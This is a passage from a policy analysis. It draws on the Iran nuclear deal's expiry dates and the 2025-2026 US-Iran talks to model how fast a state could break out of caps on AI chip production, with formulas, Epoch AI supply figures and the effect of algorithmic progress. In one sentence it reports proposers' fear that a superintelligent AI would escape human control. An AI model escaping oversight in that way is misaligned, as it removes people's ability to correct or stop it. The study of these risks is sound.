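The first of the deal's main limits on Iran's nuclear programme was due to lapse in January 2024. In January 2018, President Trump told European governments that he would leave the deal unless they agreed to fix what he saw as its flaws, and he wanted the limits to have no end date. The United States left in May 2018, while Iran was complying with the deal. The expiry dates were at the core of Trump's complaint, according to ABS News Service, but he also objected that the deal did not cover ballistic missiles or Iran's support for armed groups abroad.

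Iran stayed within the limits for another year and began to exceed them in July 2019. In February 2021 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. President Biden's administration then tried and failed to restore an agreement. Because the expiry dates were fixed, a restored deal would have been worth less with every year that passed. If Iran had returned to full compliance in January 2022, the limit on operating centrifuges would have had four years left instead of ten, unless the parties had agreed to new dates.

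Iran later accumulated about 440 kg of uranium enriched to around 60 percent. That amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's figure for one bomb, although Iran would still have had to enrich it further. The short breakout time that critics had predicted for the 2030s therefore arrived years early, because Iran broke the limits rather than waiting for them to end.

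Trump returned to office in 2025 and gave Iran 60 days to reach a new agreement. An Iranian news outlet reported that in April Iran offered to temporarily lower its enrichment to 3.67 percent and permanently stop high-level enrichment. The talks had produced no agreement by 12 June, when the IAEA declared Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. According to the Arms Control Association, the strikes set the programme back and halted near-weapons-grade enrichment, but key materials and technology for a bomb survived.

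UN sanctions returned in September 2025. Under the deal, a party that believed Iran was in serious breach could notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would come back 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August, seven weeks before this power was due to expire. They had offered to extend the deadline by up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States and cooperated with inspectors. Iran, Russia and China rejected the return of sanctions as unlawful.

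This is the clearest case in which one of the deal's expiry dates changed what a government did. Iran's breaches gave the three European governments grounds to act, but the October deadline largely explains the timing. If they had waited for further talks, they would have needed a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could have blocked. An end date on a power to punish can lead governments to use that power early, even when they would rather keep negotiating.

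We can't tell from this what Iran would have done with lawful permission to expand, or how other governments would have responded to an expansion that broke no rule. By January 2024 Iran had been exceeding other limits for more than four years, so it never had to choose whether to build a very large plant, hold back or accept a new agreement.

The Iran deal is better evidence of how expiry dates affect support for an agreement. The dates gave opponents an argument that Iran could not answer by complying. President Trump accepted that argument and withdrew the United States more than five years before the first main limit was due to lapse. It is uncertain how much the dates contributed to his decision, because he had other objections and might have left a permanent deal too. Permanent limits would not have been reliable either, since Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had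 no end date, long before most of the dated limits would have lapsed. Opponents could use the same argument about expiry dates against a chipmaking agreement with a sunset clause from the day governments signed it.

### Bargaining over years again in 2026

Talks resumed in February 2026, and how long a new restriction should last soon became a main point of dispute. In Geneva, Iran offered to suspend its nuclear activity for up to five years, according to ABS News Service. Trump decided the talks had failed, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. A ceasefire followed in early April.

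At talks in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April, the United States proposed that Iran stop enriching uranium for 20 years. Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026) reports that Iran countered with a "single digit" number of years, and ABS News Service puts the offer at up to five. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials. A suspension, unlike a permanent ban, would let Iran say it had kept its right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to make nuclear fuel. Trump was not satisfied even with his own negotiators' figure, telling the New York Post, "I don't like the 20 years," according to Torre News' *Twenty-year Iran uranium enrichment moratorium not enough* (2026).

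By June the reported figure had come down slightly. *U.S. and Iran Zero In on Four Nuclear Issues in Talks* (Sanger, 2026) reported that US officials said the agreement under discussion would halt the programme for "15 years or so". Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace* cites a CBS News report that Iran would commit "in principle" to 15 to 20 years without enrichment and would dismantle its nuclear sites in return for staged financial relief. But a source close to Iran's negotiators told the Iranian news agency Fars that Iran had not approved any text. The 15 to 20 years therefore seems to be the outline Washington hoped for, and it is not clear that Iran ever moved beyond a single-digit number of years.

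The table shows when each halt would have ended if it had begun in mid-2026.

| When reported | Length of halt | Whose position | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February and April 2026 | Up to 5 years | Iran | 2031 or earlier |
| April 2026 | 20 years | United States | 2046 |
| June 2026 | About 15 to 20 years | US officials and press reports; no confirmed Iranian agreement | 2041 to 2046 |

The suspension Iran offered would have ended in 2031, the same year the 2015 deal's limits on its stockpile and enrichment level were due to lapse. While in force, it would have been stricter than the 2015 deal, which allowed Iran to keep enriching. Rob Malley, who helped negotiate that deal for Obama and later led Biden's attempt to revive an agreement, told reporters that a suspension of "even a few years" would be better than the 2015 deal.

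Malley's comparison leaves out the uranium Iran already had. Iran had 440 kg enriched to 60 percent, and nearly all the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by that point. A halt that left this material in place would have relied on Iran being unable to restart a fairly small number of centrifuges. The United States wanted the highly enriched uranium out of the country. Iran offered instead to dilute it under monitoring, which would lengthen breakout time but leave Iran able to enrich it again later. Axios' sources named the stockpile and the enrichment halt as the main obstacles to a deal.

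### The 60 days after the memorandum

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad memorandum on 17 June 2026. It declared an end to the fighting and gave the two governments an extendable 60 days to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), citing US officials who read out the draft, reported that Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium and that the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The Arms Control Association welcomed the memorandum but noted that it did not itself block Iran's routes to a bomb.

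The nuclear talks made little progress. The two sides held technical talks in Switzerland on 21 and 28 June. Another round in Doha, which ended on 1 July, dealt mostly with the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route that Iran had largely closed during the war. The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) observed that the negotiators were revisiting issues they had supposedly settled two weeks earlier.

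On 7 July Trump declared the agreement "over", and the ceasefire broke down the next day after Iranian attacks on commercial ships. Later that month Iran suspended all its commitments under the memorandum, saying the United States had violated it first, as ProPakistani's *Iran Suspends Islamabad MoU* (2026) reports. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a nuclear agreement. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* quotes a senior Iranian official denying reports that the two sides had agreed to extend the deadline.

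Mediators kept trying in the autumn. A draft framework reported at the end of October would have had Iran send its highly enriched uranium to a third country or dilute it, with independent checks before each phase of concessions, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026). In November, Al Arabiya reported that Qatar and Pakistan had proposed limiting enrichment to 3.67 percent. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) relayed the claim as a sign that a preliminary agreement might be close. The proposal would have restored the 2015 deal's enrichment limit, whereas in April the United States had sought a complete halt.

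The next day Iran's security chief repeated that the country would not send its enriched uranium abroad, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, described the June memorandum as an "available basis" for negotiations if Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day, an Iranian naval commander said the strait remained closed and vowed to break the American blockade.

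## How to calculate breakout time for chip factories, before and after a cap expires

Iran's breakout time was roughly the remaining enrichment work divided by its centrifuges' capacity. An estimate for chip factories needs a similar division, but it also has to account for the months it takes to make a chip, however many factories are working, and for the large number of finished chips a state may already have.

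### The formula

Suppose a state has no AI accelerators and its fabs make phone chips. Once it decides to break out, its engineers have to switch the production lines to accelerators. Call the time this takes c, assuming the state already has a finished accelerator design. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

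The first wafers then have to go through the fab, and the dies (the individual pieces cut from each wafer) have to go through packaging afterward. Together, these steps take time L. Extra factories would not make either step faster, so the fixed delay is c + L.

From then on, accelerators come out at a steady rate of r a month. The state needs the threshold quantity, Q, minus the accelerators it can already use, S. Its breakout time in months is therefore

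T = c + L + (Q − S) ÷ r.

If S is already as large as Q, production time is zero, and breakout takes only as long as seizing the chips. This is a simple illustrative model, not an official method.

The scarcest input determines the production rate, r. If a state has enough logic wafers for 300,000 accelerators a month, enough packaging for 250,000 and enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 200,000, it can make 200,000 a month.

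S is the number of accelerators the state could take out of monitoring at once, which may differ from the number its companies own. It includes accelerators in inspected data centres on the state's territory, because the state could expel the inspectors and keep the hardware. Accelerators its companies own abroad are left out unless the host country cooperates.

### What tripling capacity does

This example uses a threshold quantity of 1,000,000 accelerators, a state that starts with none, a fixed delay of six months and 25 accelerators per wafer. It assumes that the state has enough memory and packaging for every wafer. All these inputs are illustrative.

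| Wafer starts a month | Accelerators a month | Months to make 1,000,000 | Breakout time (months) | Simple scaling from the first row (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 12,000 | 300,000 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 7 | 1.6 |

Tripling capacity from 4,000 to 12,000 wafer starts cuts breakout time by about 40 percent, from 16 months to 9.3. Simply dividing the 16 months by three would give 5.3 months, which is impossible because the state would not yet have finished its first accelerator. The estimate that Iran's breakout time would fall from 12 months to four was based on this kind of simple scaling. It could leave out a fixed delay because the centrifuges were already running.

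The first increase in capacity eliminates most of the breakout time. Going from 12,000 to 40,000 wafer starts more than triples capacity again, but shortens breakout time by only 2.3 months.

The formula can also be turned round to find the largest output that leaves other states enough time to respond:

largest r = (Q − S) ÷ (response time − c − L).

With the ten-month response time from the earlier example, this is 1,000,000 ÷ (10 − 6), or 250,000 accelerators a month. Making that many takes 10,000 wafer starts a month, which was the cap in the invented agreement that expired at the end of 2040. When the state in that example went to 30,000 wafer starts a month, its breakout time would have dropped to 7.3 months, nearly three months less than the other governments needed to respond.

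### When the fabs already make accelerators

The fixed delay gives this much protection only if the fabs were making something other than accelerators. If a declared fab is already making accelerators under the cap, it has wafers at every stage of production, and the state can keep every accelerator it finishes from the first day. At 4,000 wafer starts a month, the fab would need ten months instead of 16 to make 1,000,000 accelerators. At 12,000 it would need 3.3 months, and at 40,000 it would need one. In this case, tripling capacity does cut breakout time to a third, as it would have for Iran.

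Real fabs may fall between these cases. Suppose a fab can start 12,000 wafers a month, but the agreement lets it use only 4,000 for accelerators, so it makes phone chips with the rest. In a breakout, the accelerator lines would produce 600,000 accelerators during the six months before the converted phone lines had their first output. The whole fab would then produce 300,000 a month and reach the threshold 7.3 months after the breakout began. If the fab had been limited to 4,000 wafers of any kind, the state would have needed ten months. A cap on accelerators alone therefore gives less warning than a cap on all advanced wafers, although the phone industry would accept it much more easily.

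### Why finished chips can matter more than fabs

Once a cap expires, the state can make accelerators openly, and every one it keeps within reach adds to S. At 300,000 a month, it would have 900,000 after three months of output and pass the threshold early in the fourth. From then on, production time would be zero, whether its fabs could start 4,000 wafers a month or 40,000.

Iran's breakout time would also have fallen twice, but the falls would have been five years apart. With chip factories, they could come less than four months apart unless an agreement separately limited the stock of accelerators. Those accelerators would also need no further manufacturing, whereas Iran would still have had to enrich its stockpile further.

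The stock also grows while a cap is in force. A state that starts 4,000 wafers a month, in full compliance, makes 1,000,000 accelerators in ten months and 12 million in ten years. Many of the older ones would be out of date by then. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. If each accelerator counts for four years, the stock stops growing at 48 months of output. To keep the stock below 1,000,000, a cap would have to limit output to about 20,800 accelerators a month, or about 830 wafer starts.

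A higher cap would keep breakout time above zero only if something stopped the state from taking the accelerators it had already made. They might be kept in another country, or contain a lock that another government could use to disable them. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such kill-switches. Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on gathering chips in monitored facilities where an operator could cut the power from a single point. That would work against a company, but a government breaking out on its own territory could take over the switch. Their analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Cameras and inspectors would reveal a seizure quickly, but the state would still have the chips.

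Dependable locks do not exist yet. Barnett and colleagues give controls built into the hardware their lowest grade for technological readiness, which means there are not even working prototypes. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version, a secure processor attached to an AI chip. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could get round monitoring devices on or beside the chips until substantially more research is done. Until dependable locks exist, negotiators would have to count most accelerators on a state's territory towards S.

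### Breakout time with real production figures

The six-month fixed delay is realistic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component data puts the time from a finished logic wafer to the sale of an accelerator at 8 to 14 weeks, with 10 weeks as its main assumption. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the same data gives 12. Packaging takes 6 to 10 of those weeks. Neither figure includes the time a wafer spends in the fab. If that takes three to four months, L is about five to seven months. The switching time, c, could be short at TSMC, which already makes phone chips and AI chips on the same families of processes. If switching takes up to a month, the fixed delay is five to eight months.

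Twenty-five accelerators per wafer is also close to the recent average. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers spent $7.0 billion on advanced logic in 2025, enough to buy 370,000 to 400,000 wafers at $17,500 to $19,000 each. They sold about 6.4 million accelerators in the first three quarters, or 8.5 million a year at the same rate. Nvidia had also made 1.3 to 1.4 million older chips that it had not sold, mostly because of export controls. Depending on how many of those came from 2025 wafers, the average was between 21 and 27 accelerators per wafer.

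A wafer yields fewer of the largest accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85 percent of dies work, and the share is lower for bigger dies. If a wafer has room for 60 large dies and each accelerator uses two, the wafer would yield 15 to 25 accelerators, before any losses in packaging. The difference matters most for a state with little capacity. A yield of 15 instead of 25 lengthens breakout time from 16 months to 22.7 at 4,000 wafer starts a month, but only from 7 months to 7.7 at 40,000.

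Finding r requires measuring the production of all three inputs in the same unit. The table converts Epoch AI's estimates of world supply in late 2025 into accelerators, using the average amount of each input per accelerator that year.

| Input | World supply a month | Used per accelerator | Accelerators a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | About 360,000 wafers | 1/25 of a wafer | About 9 million |
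| HBM | About $3.7 billion worth | $3,200–3,700 worth | 1.0–1.2 million |
| TSMC's advanced packaging | 65,000–75,000 wafers | 1/18 to 1/15 of a wafer | 1.0–1.4 million |

These conversions are approximate, but the gap between logic capacity and HBM and packaging capacity is far too large to come from the approximations. In late 2025, HBM and packaging limited the number of accelerators the world could make to about a million a month, the same output as in the 40,000-wafer row of the worked example. A cap on logic would have to be far below total logic capacity before it restricted accelerator production.

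A state could not easily get around the memory limit. The four designers already took 97 percent of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025, so little was left to divert from other customers. Newer accelerators also need more memory. An Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes and an H100 has 80, so the same supply would equip 3.6 times as many H100s as B300s. Packaging capacity is growing faster. Industry analysts expected TSMC's packaging capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, enough for 1.4 to 2.0 million accelerators if their size did not change.

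No single state controls all of this. TSMC's packaging is mostly in Taiwan, and two of the three HBM makers are South Korean. If suppliers abroad stopped shipping during a breakout, r would fall to what the state could produce from its own inputs and stocks. The next table therefore uses the output of particular companies and of the whole world to show how breakout time changes with scale. It keeps the threshold at 1,000,000 and S at zero.

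| Scale of production | Accelerators a month | Breakout time if the lines already make accelerators | Breakout time if the state must switch lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2025 | 67,000 | 15 months | 20–23 months |
| Google's TPUs, third quarter of 2026 | 270,000 | 4 months | 9–12 months |
| Nvidia, third quarter of 2025 | 344,000 | 3 months | 8–11 months |
| World, late 2025 | 1,000,000 | 1 month | 6–9 months |

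The Nvidia and Huawei rows come from Epoch AI's sales estimates. The Google row comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which reports shipments of about 800,000 in the quarter. The illustrative 300,000 a month is therefore about what one large designer sells today.

These estimates have wide margins. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure. Its January 2026 data put Amazon's sales of Trainium2 chips in the third quarter of 2025 at 575,000, but its later component estimates use 290,000. The lower figure reduces world sales that quarter from about 900,000 accelerators a month to about 800,000. Such errors matter a lot for a small producer. If Huawei made 50% more chips than estimated, its breakout time would fall from 15 months to ten. For a state that had roughly the world's capacity but needed to switch its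 production lines, the same error would change breakout time by only a few weeks, and the length of the fixed delay would matter more.

### How many accelerators states already have

All the figures in that table assume S is zero, but it is far above zero for the states most likely to negotiate. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is 20 times the illustrative threshold.

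Counting chips is misleading, though, because some are much more powerful than others. Epoch AI usually converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and an H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, counts as 0.15. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The 20.2 million "chips" in Koopmanschap and Barten's paper are probably H100-equivalents too, since the paper's figure for China, 1.12 million, is close to Epoch AI's figure in that unit.

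About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI. The American share comes to more than 10 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and computing power they used abroad, according to an Epoch AI estimate in a press report quoted in the newsletter *Weekly* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 290,000 to 1.6 million.

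If Q is 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, both countries already have more than that, so the formula gives a production time of zero. A cap on new chips would not change this by itself. Fab capacity would affect breakout time only if an agreement first brought S below Q, which would require putting between a third and two-thirds of China's accelerators, and more than 90 percent of America's, out of their governments' reach.

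The smuggling estimate adds further uncertainty, because its low and high ends differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the whole threshold. Even if inspectors knew the exact capacity of every Chinese fab, they might still be unable to tell whether China's breakout time was zero or more than a year.

Unsold stock can also be large. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, and probably meant to sell them in China once the US government allowed it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which tracks who holds the world's AI computing power, leaves out unsold inventory. If a state with the 4,000-wafer fab seized 700,000 H200s, its breakout time would fall from 16 months to nine, assuming for simplicity that each H200 counts as one accelerator towards the threshold.

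A state with enough accelerators may still be unable to use them together, because they may belong to dozens of companies and sit in many data centres, and older models may not work well with new ones. But accelerators in a working data centre already have power, cooling and network connections, while new ones can take weeks or months to install after delivery. So a state that breaks out by taking over existing accelerators could start training sooner than one that has to make them.

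### There is no agreed threshold quantity

The Iran negotiators could use the IAEA's figure for the uranium needed for one bomb, so they did not first have to agree on how much was dangerous. There is no equivalent figure for AI accelerators, and no single event like a nuclear explosion to base one on.

One possible method starts with a forbidden training run. Developers measure the size of a run by its total arithmetic operations, and three things determine how many chips it needs:

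Q = operations in the run ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds available).

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If developers get 40 percent of that in practice and have 100 days, each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. The four agreements with rules in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would ban training runs above different sizes, and these lead to very different thresholds:

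| Proposal | Largest training run allowed (operations) | H100s needed to exceed it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | About 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | About 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | About 290,000 |

A state willing to wait 300 days would need a third as many chips. Limits on a site's processing speed give different numbers. Miotti and colleagues would cap that speed at the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre at roughly 100,000.

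Some numbers in this literature are meant for deciding what inspectors should watch, so they are unsuitable as breakout thresholds. The draft by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at 16 H100s. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as using thousands of AI chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips could jointly run a large training run, so inspectors may need to watch fairly small sites. It makes sense to start monitoring well below the level that would justify an emergency response.

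The size of existing data centres suggests a much larger threshold. According to Epoch AI, the most powerful single site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. A state might reasonably consider a rival dangerous only once it has more computing power than the leading companies already use. The appropriate threshold would also change as software and hardware advance.

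The next table shows breakout time for a range of thresholds, with the six-month fixed delay and S at zero.

| Threshold quantity | Breakout time at 100,000 accelerators a month | Breakout time at 1,000,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Just over 6 months | Just over 6 months |
| 100,000 | 7 months | 6.1 months |
| 300,000 | 9 months | 6.3 months |
| 1,000,000 | 16 months | 7 months |
| 10,000,000 | 106 months | 16 months |

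With a threshold of 5,000 accelerators, a cap would add almost no warning time. Even the smaller producer would make that many in a day and a half, so the warning would come almost entirely from the fixed delay. If its lines were already making accelerators, there would be hardly any warning. With a threshold of 10 million, the same cap would add more than seven years. A negotiator could therefore justify a generous cap by arguing for a high threshold, without disputing any facts about fabs.

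Breakout time also depends on the unit used for the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, a state making B300s needs only about 400,000 of them. At 100,000 a month, its breakout time would be ten months, compared with 16 months if the threshold were 1,000,000 individual accelerators. A state making H20s would reach that second threshold with only about 150,000 H100-equivalents of computing power.

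The formula is therefore better for comparing two caps under the same assumptions than for reliably estimating breakout time in months. Whatever the threshold, doubling r halves the production time and does not change the fixed delay. But whether a cap would give other states useful extra warning depends mostly on Q and S. Governments have not agreed on Q, and S for China is uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents.

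## How a cap can lose its effect before it expires

Other states can lose warning time even while a state obeys its capacity cap exactly. The worked example changed only capacity, so a state with a cap of 4,000 wafer starts a month always stayed 16 months from a dangerous number of accelerators. In practice, accelerators would improve, and developers would learn to do more with fewer of them. The state could also spend the years under the cap preparing to expand quickly.

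### What the cap counts

A cap on the number of accelerators leaves designers free to make each one more powerful. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, or growth of about 1.8× a year. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor's report, quotes an Epoch AI figure of 1.6× a year for the chips in leading supercomputers. If performance grows 1.7× a year and the state makes 100,000 accelerators a month, the time it needs to make the equivalent of a million of today's accelerators would fall from 16 months to 11.9 after one year and 8 after three.

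Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If better chips account for 1.6× to 1.8× of that, growth in the number of chips accounts for only about 1.4× to 1.6×, so freezing the number of chips sold would stop the smaller part of the growth. Epoch AI also reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65 percent by number but doubled in computing power. The average TPU shipped therefore became about 20 percent more powerful in three months.

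Under a cap on accelerators, a designer could put four dies in each package instead of two, and each package would still count as one. A cap on wafers would close this loophole, because the bigger package would use twice as much of the allowance. But it would not limit the gains in computing power per wafer from finer circuits and better designs.

Negotiators could also set the cap in gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), one of the scarce inputs in 2025. An Nvidia B300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but only about 2.5 times the computing power, so a memory cap would have allowed slightly less computing power as manufacturers moved from the H100 to the B300. The same cap would have failed a generation earlier, because the H100 is about three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but has the same 80 gigabytes as the A100's larger version.

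The most direct remedy is to cap computing power itself, much as Iran's plan tied the number of centrifuges to their measured output. One possible unit is total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Inspectors would test every new model, and the permitted number of wafers would fall as chips improved. If chips improved by 1.7× a year, a fab allowed to start 4,000 wafers a month in the first year would be allowed about 2,350 in the second and 280 in the sixth.

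That would be expensive for chipmakers, who would have to spread the cost of a fab over ever fewer wafers, and designers would have to show unreleased chips to inspectors from a rival state. Peak performance is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI built an index that includes both and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for computing power alone.

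### Better algorithms lower the threshold

Even a perfect cap on computing power would not limit how much developers could do with the computing power they had. Finke points out that a fixed limit on training would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the threshold quantity, Q, represents a level of ability, it falls at the same rate.

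In the worked example, Q would drop from 1,000,000 accelerators to about 333,000 in one year. At 100,000 a month, the state would need 3.3 months of production on top of the six-month fixed delay, so breakout time would fall from 16 months to 9.3. Tripling capacity would have the same effect, because either change divides Q ÷ r by three. After two years at the same cap, breakout time would be 7.1 months, or just over one month if the production lines already made accelerators.

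A falling threshold does more harm than extra capacity if the state already has accelerators within reach. Suppose the threshold, Q, is one million accelerators and the state can seize 400,000. It would have to make the other 600,000, and breakout would take 12 months. Tripling capacity would cut that to eight months, but if Q fell to a third of its level, about 333,000, the state could exceed it with the seized accelerators alone.

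The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain, because companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used and models outgrow most tests too quickly for anyone to track a long trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3× a year, but for the cost of running a model rather than training one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, gives the highest of these estimates, for reaching a level of ability that other models have already reached.

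Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment instead of comparing published models. They took one public recipe for building a model and one public training dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. Better data cut the computing power needed by 12× over the period, and better recipes cut it by 3.7×. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44×, or 1.9× a year.

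The table applies each rate to the worked example for one year, with the cap unchanged.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Breakout time if the state must switch lines | Breakout time if the lines already make accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9× | 11.3 months | 5.3 months |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 9.3 months | 3.3 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 7 months | 1 month |
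| MIRI | 60× | 6.2 months | 5 days |

Progress may also have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen data after the first stage of training. They found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figures don't isolate the effect of better algorithms, because more computing power also lowers loss. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the jump would not recur.

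A cap might itself slow the fall in Q, because some algorithms save more computing power as training runs get bigger. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that the measured gains would have been much smaller if training runs had not grown. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, so their figures would include little of this effect.

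Forethought and Davidson are debating whether AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone. A cap raises a similar question, because computing power would grow slowly or not at all. The experiments are weak evidence either way, because none used more than 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the largest run Scher and colleagues would allow. And under most production caps, a state's stock of accelerators would keep growing for several years, so its training runs could grow too.

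A lower threshold also makes cheating easier to hide. If the threshold fell threefold each year, it would drop from 1,000,000 accelerators to about 10,000 in a little over four years. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites may miss data centres smaller than roughly that size. They expect secret fabs to become feasible later. Today a fab that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly, but if the threshold fell low enough, a simpler plant would be sufficient.

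An agreement could counter this by tightening the cap as fast as Q falls. If Q fell 3× a year, the limit would go from 4,000 wafer starts a month to about 1,330 after one year and 150 after three. If the chips also improved 1.7× a year, the limit would have to fall to about 30 after three years. This would amount to closing the industry in stages. Even then, the state would have to give up most of its existing accelerators to keep its stock from exceeding the threshold.

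Scher and colleagues would restrict research instead. Their draft bans work that advances general AI and would enforce the ban through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. They think the ban is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, but they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. One missed discovery could also matter a great deal. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

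Patel and Han's result makes such a ban harder to design. If most of the gains come from data, a ban on new algorithms would not prevent them. The parties would also have to restrict how companies select, clean and generate training data, which would affect many harmless products. The result comes from small models, though, and may not hold for the largest ones.

A limit based on a model's performance would automatically account for better algorithms. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for AI developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes how this would work: each developer would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He warns that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage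 of training that teaches models to solve problems. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

Loss could not replace a production cap, because inspectors cannot measure it at a fab. Governments might use loss to decide when to revise Q, but only if developers disclosed enough about their training, which they rarely do.

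### If a rival's algorithms improve too

The threshold need not fall if the danger is that one state will overtake another. Suppose the rival has a million accelerators and both sides' algorithms improve threefold. The rival's accelerators can now do three times as much, so the state still needs a million of its own to match them, and its breakout time stays at 16 months.

This kind of threshold can even rise. In June 2025 the most powerful AI data centre had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest known site had 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI, so a state would have needed five times as much computing power to match it.

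The argument works only if both sides gain equally. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that whole lead came from algorithms that improve 3× a year, American developers would need about half as many accelerators as Chinese developers to get the same result. At 10× a year, they would need about a quarter as many. Some of the lead surely comes from having more chips, so the advantage in algorithms is probably smaller.

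This argument mostly doesn't address the concerns of the people who propose caps. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligent AI would escape human control whoever built it, and a rival with equally good algorithms would be no protection against that. Nor would such a rival be protection against an AI that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Governments concerned mainly with the balance of power could reasonably define Q simply as a share of the rival's computing power, but governments worried about losing control of AI should expect Q to fall every year.

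### Research under the cap

Under the 2015 deal, Iran could test its most advanced centrifuge, the IR-8, with uranium, starting with one machine and moving to three, then about ten, then about 20. It had to mix the enriched uranium back into the waste so that the tests added nothing to its stock. The Institute for Science and International Security thought this still gave Iran room to develop a machine that might enrich about 13 times as fast as the ones it was running.

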